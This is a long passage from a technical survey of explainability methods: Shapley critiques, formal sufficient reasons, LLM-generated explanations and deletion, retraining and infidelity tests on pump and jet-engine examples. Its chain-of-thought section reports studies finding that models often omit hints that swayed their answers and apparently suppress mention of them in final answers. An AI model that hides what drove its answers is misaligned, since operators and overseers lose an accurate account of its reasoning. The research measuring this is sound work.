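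The solver's proof is exact in both cases, but it covers only the stated domain. If a pump vibrates strongly without heating up, the rule "high vibration is enough for an alarm" fails, because the model returns 30% and raises no alarm. A new kind of fault is likely to produce such a combination. An engineer therefore has to decide which states are possible, and the value of the guarantee depends on that decision.

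Most work on formal explanations assumes that every input is possible. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this is often false, and that the main difficulty is finding the real constraints. A reason that is sufficient over all inputs remains sufficient when some inputs are ruled out, but it may no longer be minimal. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints can also produce a very large number of redundant explanations.

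For neural networks, researchers often restrict the domain to inputs close to the one they want to explain. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define sufficiency within a chosen radius. With continuous readings, the pump at (1,1) has these sufficient reasons:

| Each reading may fall by up to | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | none of the readings needs fixing |
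| 0.4 | vibration alone, or temperature alone |
| 0.55 | vibration alone |
| 1 | both together |

All four rows are correct for the same model and the same alarm. A statement that vibration is "provably sufficient" means little unless it gives the radius, and a radius chosen to keep the computation short may be unrelated to how much a real pump's readings vary.

### Do Shapley values rank features wrongly?

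A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They also found that the exact values could conflict with this definition of relevance.

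One of Huang and Marques-Silva's small examples works like an alarm with a selector switch. The alarm follows sensor A when the switch is on and sensor B when it is off. Suppose the switch is on, A reads normal and B reads high, so there is no alarm. The switch and A are enough to determine this output, so B is irrelevant. Under their assumption that all eight input combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are −0.25 for the switch, −0.375 for A and +0.125 for B. B's value is nonzero because the calculation includes coalitions in which the position of the switch is unknown.

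B still ranks last, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a simple numerical case with two features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it returns −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1.

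At (1,1) the first feature alone fixes the output, and the second is irrelevant. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Fixing the first feature raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing the second feature instead raises it to 1.25, and then fixing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0, while the second gets 0.25. With (0,0) as the baseline, the values are 0.5 and 1, so the irrelevant feature still gets the larger value. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases with continuous models, so the effect does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

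The main objection to this result is that the two methods measure different things. Sufficiency concerns which features keep the output at 1, while the Shapley value measures how much each feature contributed to the output's difference from an average. With the pump's alarm threshold at 25%, for example, temperature is irrelevant to the alarm but still has a Shapley value of 30 for the risk. Sarpong and Commey call similar conflicts between attribution methods "disagreement without error".

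*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that this doesn't justify a score of zero for a feature of paramount importance to the prediction. The reply succeeds against reading a zero as "the model did not use this", but it is less convincing against the Shapley value itself, because it relies on the assumption that importance means sufficiency. *Null importance* (2026) makes the most important practical point, that a zero may only mean that contributions of opposite sign have cancelled. A developer who wants to know whether a model ignores a sensor should therefore change that sensor's value and see whether the output changes.

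Other researchers defend SHAP by its record in use, citing its role in discoveries reported in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote this defence, reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want the most significant of these discoveries reassessed. Citation counts are not evidence of correctness, but if an experiment later confirmed a discovery, the discovery no longer depends on the SHAP score that suggested it.

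The critics accept Shapley's rule. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the value function and proposes alternatives. In one, a coalition has value 1 if fixing its features is sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score zero. For the pump's alarm at the usual threshold, vibration and temperature score 0.5 each, so the new scores no longer show that vibration raises the risk more.

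The program nuSHAP estimates these scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with those of SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three features. Average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on *iris*, a small dataset of flower measurements. Their report of "essentially no correlation" is too strong for *iris*. Low overlap also doesn't show which score is more useful, only that the two differ.

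For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so the solver's guarantee no longer holds. Continuous sensor readings make this worse if the sample consists of recorded data. For example, if no other record has a temperature of exactly 71.38 °C, temperature would count as sufficient because no other record could contradict it.

### Size and run time

The time needed to compute an exact sufficient reason depends on the type of model. Fast algorithms exist for single decision trees. For a neural network, the search calls a solver once per input feature, and each call must solve an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case.

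*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured the effect with VeriX, a leading program for this task, on a network with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons. VeriX's run time rose steeply as the images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, raising the number of questions from 100 to 2,500. The researchers had chosen such a small network so that fewer runs would hit the time limit. An inspection photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176 questions, or almost 14 hours at one second each.

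Bassan and colleagues shorten the search by merging neurons that behave alike. They bound the error this causes, so that a set of pixels proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. This set may contain more pixels than necessary, so the program enlarges the network in steps until the set is minimal. They found this substantially faster than earlier exact methods. They also checked explanations from faster methods that don't provide proofs, and most were not sufficient.

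Tree ensembles, such as XGBoost models, are harder to analyze than single trees because the solver must account for how the trees' outputs add up. nuSHAP took 1.7 to 4.5 seconds per prediction on boosted trees, but that time covers checking against a sample, not a proof over the whole domain.

For a monitored pump, the number of inputs may matter more than the type of model. The search needs one check per input, so 20 condensed features take 20 checks and a raw waveform of 20,000 samples takes 20,000. An engineer can also state a sensible range for each condensed feature, but nobody could say which waveforms are physically possible.

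## Explanations written by language models

A maintenance crew can use SHAP values, heatmaps and counterfactuals only after they have been put into words. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece, increasingly do this. People also ask LLMs for diagnoses and for the reasons behind the LLMs' own answers. All three outputs are called "LLM explanations", but each is true under different conditions.

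| Text | Made from | What it could be faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | SHAP or LIME numbers for another model | the numbers and, through them, that model |
| Diagnosis | sensor readings, manuals, repair records | the readings and documents it cites, and the state of the machine |
| Self-explanation | the LLM's own question and answer | the computation that produced the answer |

He and Martens (*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, 2026) measure a narrative's faithfulness by its agreement with the attribution, and they assume that the attribution is faithful to the model. A narrative can therefore pass their test and still misdescribe the model. A diagnosis is easier to check. If it cites a peak at 107.3 Hz and a page of the manual, an engineer can look up both without knowing how the LLM arrived at them.

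### Grid faults and building energy

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, trained small neural networks on two tables. One detects grid faults from three currents and three voltages, with 99% accuracy on held-out data. The other predicts the energy use of buildings from their size, age, number of floors and type, and accounts for 67% of the variance. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions.

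The LLM receives a summary of these results: the model type, the prediction, a ranked list of features with the direction of their influence, and two quality scores. It returns five bullet points for non-specialists. The fixed prompt includes an instruction to analyse a "plot" and report patterns visible in it, but the LLM gets no image, so any such patterns it reports are guesses based on the list.

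One of the two scores, fidelity, measures how closely the SHAP values add up to the prediction. It is 1.00 for the grid and 0.998 for the buildings, but KernelSHAP is designed to make the values add up, so a high score is little help in judging the individual values. The other score, stability, falls when a small change in the input alters the SHAP values. It is 0.998 for the grid but only 0.719 for the buildings, where a small change shifts the values by about 28% of their average size. A random forest trained on the same buildings scored 0.982. Floor area ranked first for the forest and building type ranked first for the network, so city planners would get different explanations of the same buildings depending on the model.

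An LLM given only a feature ranking can misinterpret it, even when the ranking is correct. The network's top features are the indicators "residential" and "commercial", with average absolute SHAP values of 2.40 and 2.38 on a logarithmic scale. The reported errors imply that energy use has a standard deviation of only about 1.4 on that scale. The two contributions probably largely cancel, since 94% of the buildings are one or the other and the contributions have opposite signs in both published examples.

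Both scores measure how well SHAP performs, and Nanduri and colleagues report no check of the generated sentences. Their own commentary contains an error of the kind such a check would catch. For one misclassified grid record, five of the six SHAP values lower the output, which falls from an average of 0.445 to about zero, meaning "no fault". But the commentary says the contributions seem to point to the fault class.

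### A tool-wear report that a script can check

In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system for computer-controlled milling that does check its sentences. A neural network reads ten vibration features over seven successive cutting passes and classes the tool's wear as incipient, normal or severe. The LLM then receives a record containing:

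- the predicted state and the network's confidence
- the prediction of a separate random forest
- a review flag, which goes up if confidence is below 85% or the two models disagree
- an action code: continue, replace, or review now
- an attribution and a trend for each of the five most influential features.

The program calculates each feature's attribution by replacing its value with the training average and recording how much the score of the predicted class changes. These attributions are not SHAP values.

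The LLM orders the items, connects them and puts them into words. It can't change the action code and is instructed not to introduce physical causes. Chen and colleagues explain that the attributions are "not evidence of the wear mechanism". Three of the ten features are average accelerometer readings, which mainly reflect sensor offset and drift, and the network may be using them to estimate how long a tool has been cutting.

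A script checks every number in a report against the record, along with every statement about wear, trends or the effect of a feature. Two of the authors checked 100 reports by hand and agreed with the script every time. The table gives the results for 552 records, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the LLM.

| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 228 of 349 readable reports made unsupported claims about features or trends |
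| Full record, minimal prompt | 126 reports had every number right; none was fully faithful |
| Full record, detailed prompt | 550 were fully faithful; the script could not read the other two |
| Full record, fixed template without an LLM | all 552 were fully faithful |

The zero in the second row makes the reports look worse than they were, because a report had to repeat the action code to count as fully faithful, and the minimal prompt did not ask for the code. With the detailed prompt, two other LLMs did about as well, and only one report from the three LLMs contained a wrong number.

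A template is just as accurate, so the reason to use the LLM is readability. Three machining engineers used a 1-to-5 scale to rate reports on 100 records, without knowing which method had produced each report. Average overall quality was 3.06 for a basic template, 3.67 for a better one that grouped the features and described trends, and 4.10 for the LLM. Across four such ratings, the better template achieved 59% to 77% of the LLM's improvement over the basic one, so most of the benefit came from organising the evidence. The ratings measure how useful the reports seemed to the engineers, who made no actual replacement decisions.

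An LLM can also report the record faithfully when the record is wrong. The network scored 98% when the training and test data came from the same tools but 56% on a tool it had not seen, and the LLM would report its wrong predictions as accurately as its correct ones.

### Errors that sound right

With a looser format, LLMs sometimes get the direction of a feature's influence wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), five LLMs explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, each from the three largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right for 98.6% of the features, and GPT-4o-mini for 71.2%. In 86% of these errors, the narrative presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

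In some cases, including a third of the student cases, all three values favoured the person. Two of the LLMs then described strengths as risks, and one narrative mentioned past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods.

Their data do not come from engineering, but LLMs have also been trained on a great deal of text about pumps. In the earlier example of the plant without vibration sensors, the linear model gave hot pumps a slightly lower risk. An LLM might well write that heat raised the risk, because it usually does. The narrative would then hide the unexpected negative coefficient that could have alerted an engineer to the missing sensor.

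He and Martens automatically correct LLM-written narratives that misstate a SHAP table. One LLM extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from the narrative, fixed rules compare them with the table, and an LLM rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. The comparison can't check an LLM's explanations of why a feature matters, because the SHAP table contains none. Earlier researchers tried to score such explanations by how predictable their wording was to a language model, but this did not work for explanations embedded in full paragraphs.

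### A correct note with an unsupported cause

For the pump alarm at (1,1), with a healthy pump as the baseline, the SHAP values are 40 for vibration and 30 for temperature. An LLM might turn them into this note:

> The model predicts an 80% risk of failure, compared with 10% for a healthy pump. High vibration accounts for 40 percentage points of the increase and high temperature for 30. This pattern indicates a worn bearing. Replacing the bearing will clear the alarm.

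A check of rank, sign and value gives the note full marks.

| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 80%, against 10% | the model's outputs | correct |
| Vibration adds 40 points, temperature 30 | the SHAP values | correct |
| The bearing is worn | an inspection or a vibration spectrum | unsupported |
| A new bearing will clear the alarm | readings after the repair | unsupported |

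If the note gave a misaligned shaft as the cause instead, its score would be the same. The LLM probably based its diagnosis of a worn bearing on its training text, where vibration and heat often accompany bearing wear. That may be a reasonable guess. Suppose the plant's repair records show that six in ten pumps with high vibration and temperature readings had worn bearings and the other four had misaligned shafts. Such a note would be right six times in ten, but a reader could not learn that rate from the note or the SHAP values.

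An honest explanation would end with "These readings do not distinguish a worn bearing from a misaligned shaft. Check the envelope spectrum for the bearing's defect frequencies before ordering parts."

### Diagnoses from readings and manuals

An LLM that also receives the spectrum, the manual and the repair history could have grounds for naming the bearing. In their review, Chen and colleagues describe LLMs trained on sensor signals paired with text, systems that consult a structured knowledge base on aircraft equipment, and groups of LLMs that run analysis tools on bearing data and log where their conclusions came from. They say most of this work aims to make classification more accurate.

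High accuracy on known faults is evidence that the LLM's diagnoses are correct, but not that its written reasons produced them. If an operator had already typed "bearing?" into the work order, the LLM might adopt that suggestion and cite only the spectrum in its explanation.

### Does stated reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Many recent LLMs write a chain of thought, a step-by-step text, before they answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways this text can be unfaithful: it can contain reasoning that does not represent the model's own, or omit something that was causally important.

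Researchers test a chain of thought for omissions by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the chain of thought should mention the hint. In a 2025 Anthropic study, the chain of thought of the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

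Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs across the 12 models. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these runs ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 53.9% for hints about what the user believed. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

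These rates depend partly on how researchers count. When Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) even cites the 2025 study for a rate below 20%.

A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Part of the gap may exist simply because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it and leaves out many things. Either way, an operator who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn that the model followed a hint.

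Models may also be less likely to mention a hint when it is helpful. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same pattern held in a plant, a model's explanation would be most likely to leave out an operator's hunch when the hunch was correct.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether self-explanations help to predict what a model will do. Their 18 models answered yes-or-no questions, for example whether a described employee would soon leave, and explained each answer. Five other LLMs then predicted the model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

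(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped the predictors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong. The rate was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

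A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that LLMs have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Both views can be partly right, because if a model has learned to associate overtime with resignations, that association will affect both its answer and its explanation, even if the model can't inspect its own computation.

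Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." The card doesn't cover the company's newer models.

### Looking inside the network

These tests compare written explanations with behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies a network's internal features and its circuits, which are chains of features that lead from an input to an output. It can test a claim about a computation by changing that computation.

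The small pump network from the discussion of heatmaps has a hidden neuron *h* that is active only when the vibration and heat readings are both high. Switching it off lowers the risk at (1,1) from 80% to 40% and changes no other row of the table. This confirms that the network has a separate part for the combination of vibration and heat. The experiment would refute an LLM-written explanation that the network only adds two separate effects.

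The neurons in a language model do not each correspond to a single concept. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The approach generally assumes that a concept is a direction in the layer's activity, which is often but not always true.

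Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect where a language model's stated reasoning becomes unfaithful to its computation. For each piece of text the model generates, they translate its internal state at each layer into words. They then trace how concepts emerge, pass from layer to layer and reach the output, and train a classifier on these traces. They report that the method carries over to other datasets and kinds of model. But the classifier is also a learned model and can be wrong, and the translation into words is itself an explanation whose faithfulness needs testing.

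Such checks also require access to the network's internals. A plant that uses a commercial LLM over the internet normally has no such access, so its engineers cannot run the checks.

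## Whether an explanation describes the model: faithfulness and stability

An engineer who can run a model on inputs they choose can test an explanation of it without seeing inside the model. However, they have no known correct explanation to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare an explanation with the model's behaviour on altered inputs, while tests of stability compare it with other explanations of the same case or a similar one.

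### Deleting and inserting features

To draw a deletion curve, an engineer ranks the features by the size of their attributions, replaces them with reference values one at a time, and plots the model's output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should change quickly. An insertion curve starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should soon approach its original value. The risks for the pump at (1,1), with a healthy pump as the reference, are as follows.

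| Order | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| vibration first | 80%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 80% |
| temperature first | 80%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 80% |

Putting vibration first does better on both curves, which agrees with the Shapley values of 40 and 30. However, the curves depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 69 and 1 would score just as well.

Like interventional SHAP, deletion runs the model on inputs that may never occur. In the plant whose only recorded pumps are at (0,0) and (1,1), suppose retraining lowers the risk at (1,0) from 30% to 10%. The risk then falls from 80% to 10% when temperature is deleted and stays at 10% when vibration is deleted too, so temperature appears to matter more than vibration.

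With images, this problem can make any ranking of pixels look good. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, the accuracy of a standard image network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Even a random ranking would therefore look like an excellent explanation, so a deletion curve means little unless it is compared with the curve for a random ranking.

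### Removing features and retraining

To separate the loss of information from the strangeness of the altered images, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute the attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
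4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other shares and random seeds.

A larger drop in accuracy is evidence for the explanation. After retraining, a network with 90% of the pixels removed at random still reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the drop seen without retraining came from the unfamiliar images. Hooker and colleagues also made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly even under this worst possible ranking. With retraining, its accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

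On three large image datasets, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, did much better. The experiment required training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, and few engineering teams have the computing resources for that.

ROAR's weakness is that it tests a new model. It measures whether the removed pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels lack, but the original network may have used different information. Its scores can also improve when a map has gained no information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps without using the model or the data, which cannot add such information, and often got better scores. They attribute this to ROAR scoring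 blurry maps higher. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their score close to Grad-CAM's. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a variant called ROAD. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD followed concerns about replacing pixels with a fixed value.

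### Infidelity and sensitivity

Deletion curves ignore the size of an attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that includes it:

infidelity = average of [ *I* · *φ* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Here *I* is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses, and *φ* is the explanation, with one number per feature. *I* · *φ* is the change in output the explanation predicts, and the inner bracket is the actual change. Lower values are better.

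For the pump at (1,1), the actual falls in risk are 60 points for vibration, 50 for temperature and 70 for both. The following table compares the Shapley values with the gradient.

| Changes tested | Shapley values (40, 30) | Gradient (60, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| one reading at a time | 400 | 0 |
| both readings together | 0 | 1,600 |
| all three changes equally often | 267 | 533 |

Either explanation can have the lower infidelity, depending on the changes tested. Yeh and colleagues prove this more generally. The explanation with the lowest possible infidelity is the gradient for tiny changes to one feature, and the Shapley values for a certain distribution over coalitions of features. An explanation with low infidelity therefore predicts the model's response to the changes the tester chose, which may not be the changes an operator cares about.

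Their measure of stability, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance *r*:

max-sensitivity = max ‖*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*x*)‖ over all *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

If both pump readings can vary continuously and fall from 1 to 0.95, the Shapley values fall from 40 and 30 to about 37 and 28, a distance of 3.8. An explanation that always gave 35 and 35 would have zero sensitivity but be useless. Where a model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation must change abruptly too, so low sensitivity is desirable only if the explanation is also faithful. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can both lower sensitivity and improve faithfulness.

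KernelSHAP and LIME explanations also vary between runs because both methods sample at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first compares each method's explanations across different random seeds. It then counts a later change as large only if it exceeds 95% of these differences. Without this comparison, an engineer could mistake sampling noise for an effect of the input.

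The open-source Python toolkit Quantus includes tests of faithfulness and sensitivity, as well as the weight-randomisation test for heatmaps. The OpenXAI benchmark measures similar properties. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that OpenXAI does not compare explanations across different types of model. Software makes the tests easy to run, but the user still has to choose the reference values and the changes to test.

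### Testing explanations of predicted engine life

Most studies that explain predictions of remaining useful life (RUL) show heatmaps without testing them. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (October 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues ran several of these tests on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated jet-engine data. They trained three small networks: a convolutional network (CNN); an LSTM, which carries a memory from one flight cycle to the next; and a Transformer, which uses attention weights to combine information from different cycles. Each network received the last 30 cycles of sensor readings and predicted the RUL, capped at 125 cycles.

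The main tests used FD001, a subset with one operating condition and wear in the high-pressure compressor. FD003 adds wear in the fan. The table gives the root-mean-square error in cycles and the official C-MAPSS score, for which lower is better. Overestimates add more to the score than underestimates of the same size. An overestimate of 10 cycles adds 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 for an underestimate of 10.

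| Network | FD001 error | FD001 score | FD003 error | FD003 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 18.70 | 905.1 | 19.65 | 1,039.5 |
| LSTM | 15.54 | 436.1 | 13.67 | 324.5 |
| Transformer | 16.13 | 807.0 | 15.88 | 608.2 |

Published deep CNNs often reach errors of 12 to 16 cycles on FD001, so these networks are typical in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues wanted models accurate enough to be worth explaining and were not trying to set a record.

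They computed three kinds of heatmap over sensors and cycles. Integrated gradients used an input of zeros as the baseline, which after rescaling represents every sensor at its average training value. Occlusion set three successive readings of one sensor to zero and recorded the fall in predicted RUL. The third heatmap showed the Transformer's attention weights, which give one number per cycle and so cannot distinguish between sensors.

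The deletion test set the top 20% of cells to zero, and the insertion test put only those cells into an input of zeros. The study also added noise of 0.05 standard deviations to the readings and trained a second LSTM with a different random seed. The results come from 40 FD001 test engines.

| Heatmap | Change in RUL after deletion | Remaining gap after insertion | Rank correlation under noise | Rank correlation between seeds |
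|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (LSTM) | 35.79 cycles | 11.68 cycles | 0.981 | 0.634 |
| Occlusion (LSTM) | 35.26 cycles | 10.68 cycles | 0.980 | 0.559 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 12.61 cycles | 39.13 cycles | 0.982 | not tested |

All three heatmaps hardly change under noise, but attention does much worse than the other two in the deletion and insertion tests. A heatmap that is stable under noise may therefore still describe the network poorly. Stability under noise also does not imply stability under retraining, since the correlations between the two LSTMs are only 0.634 and 0.559.

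The table overstates the evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that engineers should prefer integrated gradients or occlusion to attention. The attention weights come from a different network, whose predictions may simply respond less to deleted readings. The attention test also has to delete six whole cycles, while the tests of the other two methods can target the most influential sensors. Integrated gradients and occlusion have a further advantage because they use zero as their reference, as the deletion test does. Finally, without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 35-cycle change would occur if the same number of readings were deleted at random.

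The study repeated the deletion test on FD002 and FD004, which have six operating conditions each, using one LSTM and 20 engines per subset. Occlusion now changed the predicted RUL more than integrated gradients did, by 60.8 against 41.5 cycles on FD002 and 51.6 against 35.1 on FD004. The two methods are therefore not interchangeable, even though they tied on FD001. The study also announces a comparison of heatmaps for engines with similar RULs but gives no figures for it. For a secondary test on a table of machine failures, it reports only that deleting a tree model's top features changed the model's score.

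The study recommends that a report for a maintenance engineer include the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between retrained models. This would improve on a heatmap alone, especially with a random ranking drawn on the same plot. Nguyen and colleagues call a heatmap "a poster, not a diagnosis" if deleting 20% of the cells barely changes the prediction. But a heatmap that passes this test is not a diagnosis either, because the test doesn't check the state of the engine.

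### When two methods disagree

Comparing two explanations of one prediction takes less work than any of these tests. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but 24 thought the numerical values could not be compared across methods.

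Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from these answers. Suppose one method gives vibration +40, temperature +30, pressure −10 and speed +5, and another gives vibration +35, speed +20, temperature +15 and pressure −5.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| feature agreement | share of the top *k* features that both lists contain | 2/3 for *k* = 3 |
| rank agreement | as above, but only features in the same position | 1/3 |
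| sign agreement | as above, but only features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| signed rank agreement | as above, but with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | 0.4 for all four |
| pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 4/6 |

They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to several models. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Agreement was generally worse on credit data with 20 features and worse still on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single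 pixels.

On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but there was little agreement between these two pairs. This is to be expected, since only the methods in the second pair depend on how far a feature is from a baseline. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because the methods correctly measure different things, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist would at least show what each method measured.

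Practitioners had no systematic way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations that differed to varying degrees and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When the explanations disagreed and one came from KernelSHAP, people chose it 66.7% of the time.

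*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model but ranked them differently. The rank correlation (Kendall's *τ*) was 0.43, which is not statistically significant for eight features, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. A list of the top ten factors would therefore look similar with either method, but the factor named as most important would depend on the method.

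Agreement between explainers does not prove that their explanations are faithful to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a network so that different explainers agree about it, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. Two methods that use the same unsuitable baseline can also agree while both give misleading explanations.

### Two gauges that always agree

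Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. Suppose two pressure gauges on the same pipe always show the same value. A model can predict the pressure from gauge 1, gauge 2 or their average. When both gauges read 100 and the baseline is zero, the attributions are as follows.

| Model | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Prediction if gauge 1 fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
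| *x*₂ | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The models predict equally well on all the records, so they belong to the same Rashomon set, and retraining could replace one with another. Each attribution is faithful to its own model, so the instability reflects a real difference between the models. This matters to the plant, which presumably installed a second gauge as a backup for the first.

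The tests above give different results in this case. Deletion gives the right result for the model *x*₁, because setting gauge 1 to zero removes the whole prediction. In ROAR, a new model would learn to use gauge 2 and lose no accuracy, which would suggest that gauge 1 never mattered. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing features in steps, since accuracy drops sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. Conditional SHAP values, which share credit between redundant features, are stable across the three models but don't show which models rely on a single gauge.

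The engineer can also treat the gauges as a group, which gets a total attribution of 100 in every model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. For a redundant pair of gauges, a useful report would give the group's total and the model's output with each gauge disconnected in turn.

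### What SHAP and integrated gradients leave open

Some limits of attributions are provable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model responds to one feature near its present value, for example whether the output rises or falls. Their main theorem has these premises:

- The attribution method is complete, so the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
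- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model.
- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.
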